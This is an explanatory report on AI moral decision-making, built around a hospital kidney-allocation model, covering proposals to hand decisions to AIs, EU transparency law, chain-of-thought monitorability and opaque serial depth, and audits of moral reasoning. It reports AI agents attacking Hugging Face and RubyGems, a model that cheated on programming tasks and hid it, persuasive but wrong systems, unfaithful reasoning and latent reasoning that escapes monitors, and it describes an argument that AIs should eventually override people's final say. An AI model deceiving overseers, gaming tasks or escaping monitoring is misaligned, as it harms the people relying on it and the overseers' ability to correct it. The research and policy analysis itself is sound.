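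Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let such AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that published it as a personal guest post.

According to the essay, AI systems could become more virtuous than people, because developers can train them with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped people without any. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a rapidly changing world. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that seemed normal at the time, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. The systems should therefore keep examining moral arguments and revising their values, because fixing today's values permanently would be like letting the ancient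 Egyptians settle morality for all later generations.

People could instead consult the system and keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as a temporary stage but says that in the long run it would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would tend to reject the advice they most needed. For example, if an AI system concluded that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency, most people would probably ignore it.

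The essay sets demanding conditions for any handoff to AI. There should be strong evidence that the systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals, and professional philosophers could help judge whether they reason better than the best humans. The systems would also need stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and success in lower-stakes work such as running a company. An early handoff should ideally be reversible. The author answers the complaint that people would lose their say by arguing that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that people could keep control of the solar system while AI governed more distant resources. The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, because voters can remove a government without showing that they understand policy better.

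This proposal became part of a public argument about "handoverism" in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an Axios report that AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he or the company supported a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he does support one. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

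The most serious objection is that people could not tell a system with superior moral judgment from a persuasive one that was wrong. Suppose two systems each tell the transplant committee to stop counting years of life altogether. One has discovered a moral truth that people have missed, while the other has a mistaken theory and defends it skillfully. Both convince the members by answering every objection they can think of. Publishing the full reasoning wouldn't help much if the faulty step looked sound to every human reader. The committee also couldn't safely reject conclusions just because they seemed outrageous, since many people in slave-owning societies would have rejected abolition for that reason.

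The comparison with Carlsen hides this difficulty because a beginner who can't follow his moves can still see who wins, whereas moral arguments have no such clear outcome. If the history of moral error shows that people are as bad at recognising their own moral mistakes as Bentham's Bulldog believes, they are also poorly placed to certify that a machine is free of them.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, concedes that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but gives about 60 percent odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal is an "escalating ladder". Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever they conclude, and developers would use the grades to produce a system somewhat better than the philosophers. That system would then grade the next. People can often recognise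 better philosophy than they can write, and the ladder relies on this ability. But the ability may run out at some level, and equally skilled reasoners might still reach incompatible theories. Grading also rewards whatever impresses the grader, so a small weakness for elegant but unsound arguments could grow with each generation. In a podcast with Bentham's Bulldog, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

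Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligent systems that reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. The developers would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or forecasting, and then ask that system about ethics. This would at least provide a track record that nobody could fake with rhetoric. But as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, ethics may require something those tests don't measure, such as the right starting intuitions. The easy kidney pairs raised the same problem on a much smaller scale.

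Bentham's Bulldog would trust conclusions more if several methods and systems agreed on them. Agreement is good evidence when the systems could easily have disagreed, but weaker evidence if they learned from the same texts and from graders with the same tastes.

An AI's disposition may be a bigger obstacle than its ability. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith worries more about whether AI will be disposed to do such philosophy, and notes that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate. A system could present an argument despite being able to find its flaw, because training had rewarded it for convincing people.

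These tests would not have to be perfect to justify some reliance. If several independently built systems with excellent records recommended a surprising rule for allocating kidneys, a hospital might reasonably try it for a year, monitor the results and keep the power to drop it. Handing over such decisions permanently would require far stronger evidence, because a persuasive system with the wrong values could keep convincing people that nothing had gone wrong.

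## What would a transparency requirement demand, and what would it cost?

A law requiring the hospital's model to be transparent could make the hospital write Patient A a letter, make the developer open its files to a regulator, or forbid the developer to build that kind of model. European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. Other requirements would affect how developers design their models, and one of them would rule out every leading language model.

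### Four things a rule could require

*An explanation to the person affected* is the easiest to supply, because a language model can write A a fluent letter in seconds. Checking that the letter is true is much harder, because the available tests can show that an explanation is false but can't confirm that one is complete.

Developers could also *disclose the written reasoning to a regulator* today, since they already have the text. The regulator would then have the same evidence as the developer, including any text that misrepresents how the model reached its verdict.

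A regulator could require developers to keep a model's reasoning readable by forbidding designs that let the model reason at length in lists of numbers instead of words. This is feasible because most current models still have to write down their longer reasoning.

A rule could require *proof that people understand the reasoning*, which nobody can supply for a leading language model. A hospital under such a rule would have to replace its model with something like a scoring formula. That might be the right choice for allocating kidneys, but legislators should recognise that they would be banning language models from this work.

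### Minimum levels of interpretability

Vijayaraghavan and Badea roughly rank levels of transparency by how hard they are to build. The lowest is a black box, which shows people only its inputs and outputs. The second adds explanations that a separate method produces afterwards. The third is *algorithmic transparency*, a formal understanding of how the system learns, which in practice may mean rules or statistical limits that its behaviour will stay within. The highest is *decomposability*, which for moral decisions means an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

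A *minimum level of interpretability* is the least interpretability a given kind of system should have before people deploy it. Vijayaraghavan and Badea argue that this minimum should rise with the system's power to affect the world. A program that sorts the news by mood may need no transparency if only the person who wrote it uses it. If millions of people buy it, it could reinforce their existing opinions and polarise a whole population, so the minimum should be higher.

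The standard is also higher for more general systems. For a system with a single purpose, they recommend guarantees about behaviour. A program that only ranks kidney patients, for example, might need a guarantee that changing a patient's religion will almost never change the ranking. For a general-purpose system, they also recommend step-by-step explanations suited to the task. A language model would therefore have to meet a higher standard than the ranking program for the same decision about A and B. This is defensible, since a general model can respond to far more features of a file than the hospital could test.

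Today's language models are both powerful and general, so the rule is strictest for the systems least able to comply. In 2023, when Vijayaraghavan and Badea wrote, getting models to write out their steps looked like a promising route to the top level, but later experiments showed that those steps can be unfaithful. Vijayaraghavan and Badea's lower standard for black boxes is that explanations or decisions stay consistent across important groups of people. Even that is easy to meet in an unhelpful way, because a model that appeals to human dignity in almost every answer would be consistent.

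They acknowledge that their field is young, that their evidence is limited, and that any explanation simplifies what it explains. They recommend against systems that learn morality only from examples, because such systems may learn the wrong principles. None of this refutes the rule, so if no current model meets the minimum for allocating organs, the hospital may have to wait until one does.

### Asking only for partial transparency

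In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) thinks waiting for full transparency is a mistake. Earlier writers on machine ethics assumed they could inspect a system's rules, but a language model's decisions are spread across billions of parameters. Brophy calls the demand for full transparency a "category error" because it applies expectations about human minds to something without a human mind.

Brophy instead proposes ten criteria, most of which concern behaviour. They include agreement with widely accepted moral principles, sensitivity to context, and *corrigibility* (openness to correction). Another is *partial transparency*, meaning useful but incomplete insight into how the model reasons, for example through its written reasoning. Brophy also wants a model to offer reasons that people can understand and assess, even if it constructs them after the decision.

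This standard is achievable and would let the hospital use its model now, but the argument for it goes too far. Asking whether B's place on the form changed the recommendation doesn't assume that the model has a mind, any more than asking why a bridge collapsed assumes that it had intentions. Researchers can answer such questions by experiment. The demand for full transparency makes sense, although full transparency is out of reach for now, which is a good practical reason to ask for less.

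Brophy also redefines moral competence as reliable behaviour, which blurs the line between competence and mere performance. Partial transparency is most useful to the hospital if it can help tell the two apart, so a rule should specify which questions inspectors must be able to answer with it. An inspector can test whether social status affected a ranking, but can't test a general requirement that the model be "reasonably transparent".

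### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. These requirements help the hospital, but they don't give Patient A a right to see any information.

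Article 86 covers people in A's position. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital might reply that the model recommended B, the committee agreed, and B's extra years of life were decisive.

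A might not qualify even for that. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's third annex. These include emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services such as health care, but the annex doesn't mention organ allocation by name. A's lawyer would have to argue that the hospital's model falls under one of the listed uses. If the model counted as high-risk only because it was part of a medical device, Article 86 would not apply.

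An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter but depends on the same classification, so A may not be able to make much use of it before the first of these dates.

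The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions with serious effects that organisations make solely by automated means, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A committee that approves nearly every recommendation would therefore do little to exempt the hospital from these rules.

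The leading ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

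The hospital could provide the last kind of explanation without being able to read its model. It could rerun A's file with more expected years of life, find the point at which the recommendation switches, and tell A what that point is. This explanation would be accurate, because it would come from the model's behaviour instead of the model's account of its reasoning, but A still wouldn't know why years of life should outweigh having a dependent.

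### Does any law require faithful explanations?

The words "actually applied" bring EU law close to requiring faithfulness. If the model chose B because of the order of the form, a letter about years of life would not describe the principle it applied. But neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a faithfulness test or a pass mark. A misleading letter could easily go unnoticed, because A would need a reason to suspect the letter, and then either access to the model or a regulator willing to test the model.

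US credit law is more explicit. The official commentary on Regulation B, a federal rule against discrimination in lending, requires a lender's stated reasons for turning someone down to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring formula can comply by listing the factors that lowered the applicant's score most, but one that used a language model would have no comparable list.

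The law can require faithful explanations, and for credit it already does, but it cannot supply the missing method for producing them. Applying the credit rule to medicine would in effect require hospitals to use simpler models, or at least to limit their explanations to effects they had tested.

### Accountability after something goes wrong

Regulators and courts may also need to understand a model's reasoning after an incident. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that systems must not lose what they call scrutability as they become more capable. They point to the rogue agents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and independent researchers discovered that attack only later.

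Written reasoning can help investigators of such incidents establish whether an agent misunderstood its instructions, ignored a warning or set out to evade a restriction. The right repair would depend on which of these happened, and so might how much blame the developer deserves for releasing the agent. If the agent had planned its attack without writing anything down, investigators would have only a record of its actions.

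Accountability doesn't always require this knowledge. A legislature could make developers pay for any damage their agents cause, much as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for a bite regardless of why the animal bit. Statistical evidence could likewise show that a hospital's model disadvantaged poorer patients. But compensation does little for someone who has died waiting for a kidney, and it does little to help the hospital prevent the next mistake.

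### Testing a design before anyone builds it

If lawmakers want models to keep writing down their reasoning, they need a way to distinguish acceptable designs from unacceptable ones. The leading candidate is *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can perform without passing through something people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) introduced this measure at Google DeepMind in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

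Researchers measure a model's depth by breaking its computation into very simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and counting the operations in the longest chain where each must wait for the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of the results, then the last pair. A model with less depth must write down more of a long calculation.

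Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard language model:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the list of numbers that each layer handles for each fragment of text, and *S* is the number of fragments. The logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, processing a text of 131,072 fragments, would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the length of the text would add only 100 to the depth.

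Changing the design can have a much larger effect. *Latent reasoning*, sometimes called neuralese, feeds a model's internal numbers back into its first layer so it can keep reasoning without words. If the same model took a thousand such steps, its opaque depth would be about 8.6 million. The table shows how depth grows in the main designs that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse.

| Design | What passes from one step to the next | Longest unreadable chain |
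|---|---|---|
| Standard language model | Written text | One pass through the layers |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft repeatedly | Readable drafts | One pass through the layers |
| Recurrent network | Internal numbers, passed along the text | Grows with the length of the text |
| Latent reasoning | Internal numbers, returned to the first layer | One pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
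| Unreadable permanent memory | Stored internal numbers | No fixed limit |

Making a model larger in the ordinary way, by contrast, adds little depth. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its calculated depth at full context length is only 2.6 times as great (11,662 compared with 4,490). Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. A regulator could set a limit well above that figure and still exclude large-scale latent reasoning.

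The measure also suits regulation because an inspector can calculate it from the planned design and training method before training begins. Google DeepMind's free calculator takes a few seconds, and its results for Gemma 3 were about 28 percent higher than careful calculations by hand. Since these figures are upper limits, a company could lower its reported depth just by looking harder for a shorter calculation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the depth of a secret design as a multiple of the depth of a public one, using the same method to calculate both.

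A transparency requirement still has to define what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count the points where a model produces a kind of output it first learned from human-readable material, such as text or computer code. These points count only if the developer has not added outputs that have no human meaning or trained the model to use ordinary words as a code for its internal numbers.

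### What a depth limit would miss

Because this definition concerns where the text came from, a model can satisfy it even if its reasoning has since turned into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how garbled the text will become. A developer could also train a model to do several steps in a single pass instead of writing them out. The model would then write less, but its depth would stay the same.

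These gaps matter a great deal for moral verdicts. A limit on depth prevents a model from carrying out a long hidden calculation, but choosing between two patients doesn't require one. The rule would therefore do more to expose a plan to sabotage a computer network than to show why a model chose a patient with more years to live over one with a dependent.

A strict limit might also exclude some designs that people could monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, and finds that latent reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor, with results that depend on the task and the monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one text diffusion model keeps most of the transparency benefits of written reasoning, but that different training could make such models much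 more opaque.

A single figure can also leave a lot uncertain. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They consider even a doubling equal to years of ordinary growth. They think greater depth may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but the public evidence doesn't establish the cause.

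### The monitorability tax

Restricting designs could make AI more expensive or less capable. The *monitorability tax* is the capability or efficiency that a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Developers might accept a small tax voluntarily, but a large one will put them under pressure to abandon readable reasoning, and a government that wants to preserve it may have to require it by law.

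An ordinary model turns its final internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, into one fragment of text before it starts the next step. According to *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), choosing from a vocabulary of about 131,000 fragments conveys at most 17 bits of information, and the list itself isn't passed on. Wang and colleagues send the list back to the first layer together with the chosen fragment. The model still writes ordinary text, but it also has a channel that people can't read.

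Their models performed about as well as ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote less reasoning, as expected if some of it had moved into the private channel. Generating each fragment took less than one percent more computation.

Training took more computation because some batches went through the model more than once. In one stable run, 22 percent went through twice and 3 percent three times, which added 28 percent more passes and offset part of the gain. The models also had only a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading system, and the advantage could grow, shrink or disappear at larger scale. Other forms of latent reasoning still perform worse than written reasoning on many tasks, although they need fewer steps.

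Guesses about future systems are much higher. In an informal poll of people working on technical AI safety, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI matches people in all areas. The answers varied enormously, and the sample was not representative. Nobody can properly measure the efficiency lost by requiring readable reasoning until someone builds a leading model without it, and by then it may be too late to discourage the design.

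None of these figures directly measures what the hospital would lose. Extra training data matters a great deal to a company competing to build the most capable model. A transplant committee deciding a few cases a week could easily accept a slower model, or one a year behind the best, if its recommendations were easier to understand. But hospitals mostly buy models that developers design for other customers.

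### Training models to be more readable

The tax would matter less if developers could restore readable reasoning cheaply, and the extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar developed may help them do so. For each question, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each with its own answer. The reward compares how probable an answer is after its own reasoning with how probable it is on average after all of them:

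reward = log (probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the reasoning)

The full version also divides by the length of the answer. Suppose the hospital's model writes two pieces of reasoning, and the answer "Patient B" has a probability of 90 percent after the first and 10 percent after the second. The average is 50 percent, so the reward for the first is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 90 percent after both, the reward would be zero, because the choice of reasoning would not have affected the probability of the answer.

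In one experiment, Bakker and Anwar first trained a model to write less, which saved computation but made its reasoning harder to monitor. On a set of difficult science questions, their method then recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability while keeping 80 percent of the savings. Within an existing design, making a model easier to monitor may therefore take only modestly more computation.

They also tested a model on moral questions using SCRUPLES, a set of ethical judgments. They looked for passages in the written reasoning that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only 15 percent of responses contained such a passage before the extra training and 18 percent did afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. When the question contained a hint towards one answer, the share rose from 24 to 32 percent, though this increase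 is also uncertain. The reasoning became about twice as long in both cases.

In most of these ethical judgments, no single passage of reasoning had a large, detectable effect on the verdict, even after training designed to make the reasoning matter. Many small effects could still have added up. But the result is consistent with the suspicion that models often settle moral questions without relying on the reasoning they write, and regulators shouldn't assume that success on science questions will carry over to moral ones.

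The training can make a model reveal how it already makes decisions, or it can change how the model decides so that its reasoning is easier to read. In a programming experiment, Bakker and Anwar started with a model that cheated on 86 percent of its tasks and hid it. After training, it cheated on 27 percent, mostly because it now wrote different reasoning that led to honest solutions. That change was an improvement, but if the same training made a kidney model easier to read by changing which patients it favoured, the hospital would have to evaluate the model's moral judgments again.

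Bakker and Anwar don't yet know whether the improvement will survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. Informative text can also be useless to a reader who doesn't know how to interpret it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that the reasoning must carry information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this alone is not enough.

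### Why it is hard to hold back alone

Suppose two rival developers would both prefer a world in which people can read what their models are thinking, but a more efficient design would make that reasoning unreadable. Each has a reason to switch to that design whatever its rival does, either to gain an advantage or to avoid falling behind. They may both end up with unreadable models and no lead over each other. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this as a coordination problem.

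Developers also have some incentive to keep reasoning readable, because it makes faults easier to find and supports their claims that a model is safe. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that AI companies' published risk reports depend heavily on readable reasoning, since they assume that a model could not plan sophisticated sabotage without writing about it. But a developer keeps most of the profit from a better model and bears only part of the harm if monitoring fails.

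A higher tax would require a stronger remedy. If the tax is low, Delaney and colleagues think voluntary agreements between companies might be enough. A higher tax would call for national rules, and for an international agreement if developers could escape those rules by moving abroad. Whatever the size of the tax, they want developers to publish monitorability tests, governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance, and researchers to work on monitoring less readable designs in case these efforts fail.

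The industry has gone some way towards the voluntary option. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by leading AI companies. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish such tests and, all else being equal, avoid training written reasoning to "look nice". The phrase "all else being equal" lets each company decide when to make an exception.

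Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes firmer commitments. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Outside experts would verify the figures and review the evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy on how much readability it would give up for better performance.

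Verification need not expose a company's secrets. Redwood Research suggests that outsiders could interview employees, and that employees could tell them in confidence if the company had reported false figures. Covering prototypes matters because abandoning a design is cheaper before a company has built its next product on it.

Disclosure alone would not remove the incentive to switch to opaque designs. Each company could see whether its rivals were still holding back, which any agreement needs, but it could also see when one had gained an advantage by switching. A ban would change the incentive directly if governments could enforce it everywhere leading developers work. If the ban collapsed after several years, companies might suddenly apply far more computing power to the newly permitted designs, leaving people little time to learn how to monitor the results.

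## What can an audit establish about a model's moral reasoning?

An audit can show that a model's moral reasoning has a particular fault, and a large audit can put a rough limit on how often a clearly defined failure occurs. Audits can't yet show that a model reaches its verdicts because of the considerations that matter, so people can easily read more into a clean report than the evidence supports.

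### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the hospital keeps its language model and hires an auditor. The auditor could study the model's verdicts, the reasons it gives, its internal activity, and how the developer built and tested it.

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Permission to run many cases | Whether irrelevant details change a recommendation | How the model reached it |
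| Stated reasons | The model's explanations and, ideally, its raw written reasoning | Contradictions, false premises, missing considerations | Whether these reasons caused the verdict |
| Internal activity | The model itself, or the developer's help | Whether altering a represented consideration alters the verdict | Whether something nobody looked for also matters |
| The developer's procedures | Documents, test records, interviews with staff | Whether the developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly | How the model behaves in this hospital |

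An auditor who can only submit cases and read the answers can still learn a lot if the system tested is the one the hospital uses. Libert and colleagues report that changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, can shift the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. An audit at one temperature may therefore reveal little about the same model at another. The auditor should use the hospital's temperature setting, its instructions to the model and its usual format for patient files.

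An auditor can learn things from the developer's records that no number of test cases would reveal. For example, a developer might have tried ten versions of a fairness test and published only the one its model passed. The auditor could discover this from the test logs or from employees, but not by questioning the model.

### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. The roadmap by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance from moral competence and explains why matching human judgments isn't enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the three obstacles the roadmap identifies.

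The *facsimile problem* is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes the standard moral test questions and much commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions that would catch a model guessing the expected answer. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination, in which a father becomes his own half-brother. An auditor of the hospital's model could write a case that looks like the usual choice between A and B, but add near the end of the file that B has refused the operation. A model that had only learned to favour the patient with more years to gain would still choose B.

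*Moral multidimensionality* means that many considerations interact, and a model has to separate them from irrelevant details. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. An auditor therefore has to check that verdicts respond to relevant details and stay the same when irrelevant ones change. Both checks are needed because a model that always chose the first patient on the form would pass any test that only reworded the files.

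Libert and colleagues built both requirements into their three simulated jobs. They wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times. As the severity rose, a model could keep its verdict or switch once, but it should not go back and forth. They also wrote versions in which everyone affected preferred the same option and everyone in authority permitted it, so choosing the other was clearly a mistake. The full test took 10,500 runs per model. None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three jobs, and success in one job did not predict success in another.

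The remaining obstacle is *pluralism*. A model can argue from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable view of its own, so it might defend B on utilitarian grounds today and A on grounds of fairness tomorrow. An auditor who asks once will see only one of these answers.

*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by the Johns Hopkins University philosopher Lazar and colleagues, describes a way to test whether a model has a stable view. The researchers used 100 "ladders", each with seven statements that differed only in the amount of something important. In the kidney case, a ladder might describe patients who would gain from five to thirty-five years, in steps of five. Each model chose between every statement on a ladder and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose a statement more often the higher it is on the ladder.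 The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, compared with 10 percent for a model that had received only the first stage of training.

Showing that a model's moral reasoning is coherent doesn't settle which values the model should have. Haas and colleagues point out that morality varies across cultures and areas of life, and suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Even then, someone would have to decide which culture's test to apply to a model used in a hospital whose patients come from many cultures.

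### Does the model notice what matters?

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, combining them into a judgment, and recognising what further information is needed. If a twenty-page transplant file mentioned A's dependent in only one line, a model could miss that line, weigh everything else perfectly, and still treat A badly.

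In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public analysed twelve scenarios from earlier research. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each ability. The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score, β. When the human answers have a score of zero, the chance that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the human one is:

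P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for noticing relevant features, which means assessors would prefer its answer about 58 percent of the time. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five abilities.

Kilov and colleagues suspected that the scenarios had made the hardest part of the task, noticing what matters morally, too easy. A typical test case leaves out irrelevant facts and uses words such as "steal" or "betray" that signal what matters. For the second experiment, they used twelve unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than ordinary people at noticing what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored slightly above the human answers in the first experiment, now scored −0.35,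 meaning assessors would prefer its answer only about 41 percent of the time.

This was an important warning about tidy test cases, though the evidence was limited. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers had picked the best human answer for each story, which makes the comparison harder for the models. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had also helped to rewrite the stories. For auditors, the most interesting result was that the philosophers' answers did no better than the public's. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the assessors couldn't recognise the better analysis. If they couldn't, they would also be poor judges of a model that reasoned better than they did.

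Lazar now considers the dataset too small and describes a much larger follow-up, for which the researchers generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant material, such as a long chat transcript. Leading models produced very similar lists both times, but a tiny model did not, so the test can detect at least some failures.

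*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares the lists with a fixed procedure, which doesn't have to make moral judgments. Using a language model as the judge would be circular, because it might lack the sensitivity it was grading. But the comparison measures only stability, so a model that overlooked A's dependent in both versions of the file would get a perfect score. Lazar acknowledges that the leading models may have mastered the task or that the test may be too easy.

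### Knowing the considerations and using them

An audit's result can depend heavily on the scoring, as a dispute about another dataset, MoReBench, shows. Philosophers wrote detailed scoring guides for its 1,000 moral dilemmas. The strongest models' analyses met about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria, which looked like a poor result.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers had written scoring guides that tried to list everything a good answer might contain, while the models had written ordinary analyses, which leave things out. Nobody had measured how well a philosopher's own analysis would score. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write scoring guides too. On a sample of 100 cases, the guides from three leading models included 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the content in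 the philosophers' guides.

They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. After they used models to rewrite these criteria more generally, the average score for the models' original analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

These results show that a low score can reflect the wording of the test as much as the ability of the model. They are weaker evidence of careful moral thought. Four much smaller models captured 81.2 to 86.2 percent of the philosophers' content, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models can also identify most of the relevant considerations, or the measure can't distinguish a thoughtful guide from a long, generic one. More general criteria are also easier to satisfy. The small models' ordinary analyses scored only 53.5 to 58.4 percent under the original criteria,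 so a model that can produce a good checklist may not use all of it. Zhu and Lazar accept that their findings concern only tidy, written dilemmas.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests miss half of the subject anyway. They distinguish the *moral value problem*, which is whether a model's outputs reflect what people care about, from the *moral norm problem*, which is whether it can work out what a moral principle requires in a particular case. To solve the value problem, a model has to predict

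P(j | q, π)

which is the probability that a member of population π would give judgment j on question q. To solve the norm problem, it has to take a moral theory and produce a judgment along with a valid argument for it from the theory's principles.

A model can describe people's values accurately without applying a policy correctly, or the reverse. Twelve of the twenty people Keswani and colleagues interviewed chose the patient in A's position, and a model that predicted this split would describe their values accurately. But if the hospital's policy gives priority to the patient who has waited longer unless the other is in immediate danger, the model might predict public opinion perfectly and still misapply the policy. Knowing that a model takes harm into account doesn't help much either. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to treat a person merely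 as a means, even if that would reduce the total.

Kierans and colleagues reviewed nine existing tests and found none that combined a shared description of moral norms, an evaluation of the model's reasoning and a check that the model could identify the relevant features for itself. They want experts to build datasets that set out what each moral theory requires. This will be difficult because followers of the same theory often disagree about what it implies. Auditing a model is easier in a hospital with a written allocation policy, since the auditor can check whether the model's argument follows from that policy, although this would not show that the policy was fair.

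### Questioning the model's argument

Henselmans and colleagues propose testing whether a model can defend its verdict against the questions its own argument raises. The test requires no correct answer and no agreed moral theory. In the kidney case, their procedure would work as follows.

1. *Elicit the verdict.* The model recommends a patient in its own words. The researchers keep the reasoning it wrote beforehand separate from the justification it gives to the user, and put each through the remaining steps.
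2. *Classify the argument.* A judge model identifies the main type of argument, usually choosing from thirteen types that the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues described. Each type comes with critical questions, which the judge adapts to the case. If the model argued from consequences, the judge might ask how certain it is that B would gain twenty years.
3. *Hear the defence.* The model answers the questions.
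4. *Score the defence.* Two judge models decide whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They score each answer and then the whole defence.

The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas. With two texts per dilemma and two judges, this should have produced 7,200 sets of scores, which they call cells. They lost 400 cells because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted and another 22 because of refusals and technical errors, which left 6,778.

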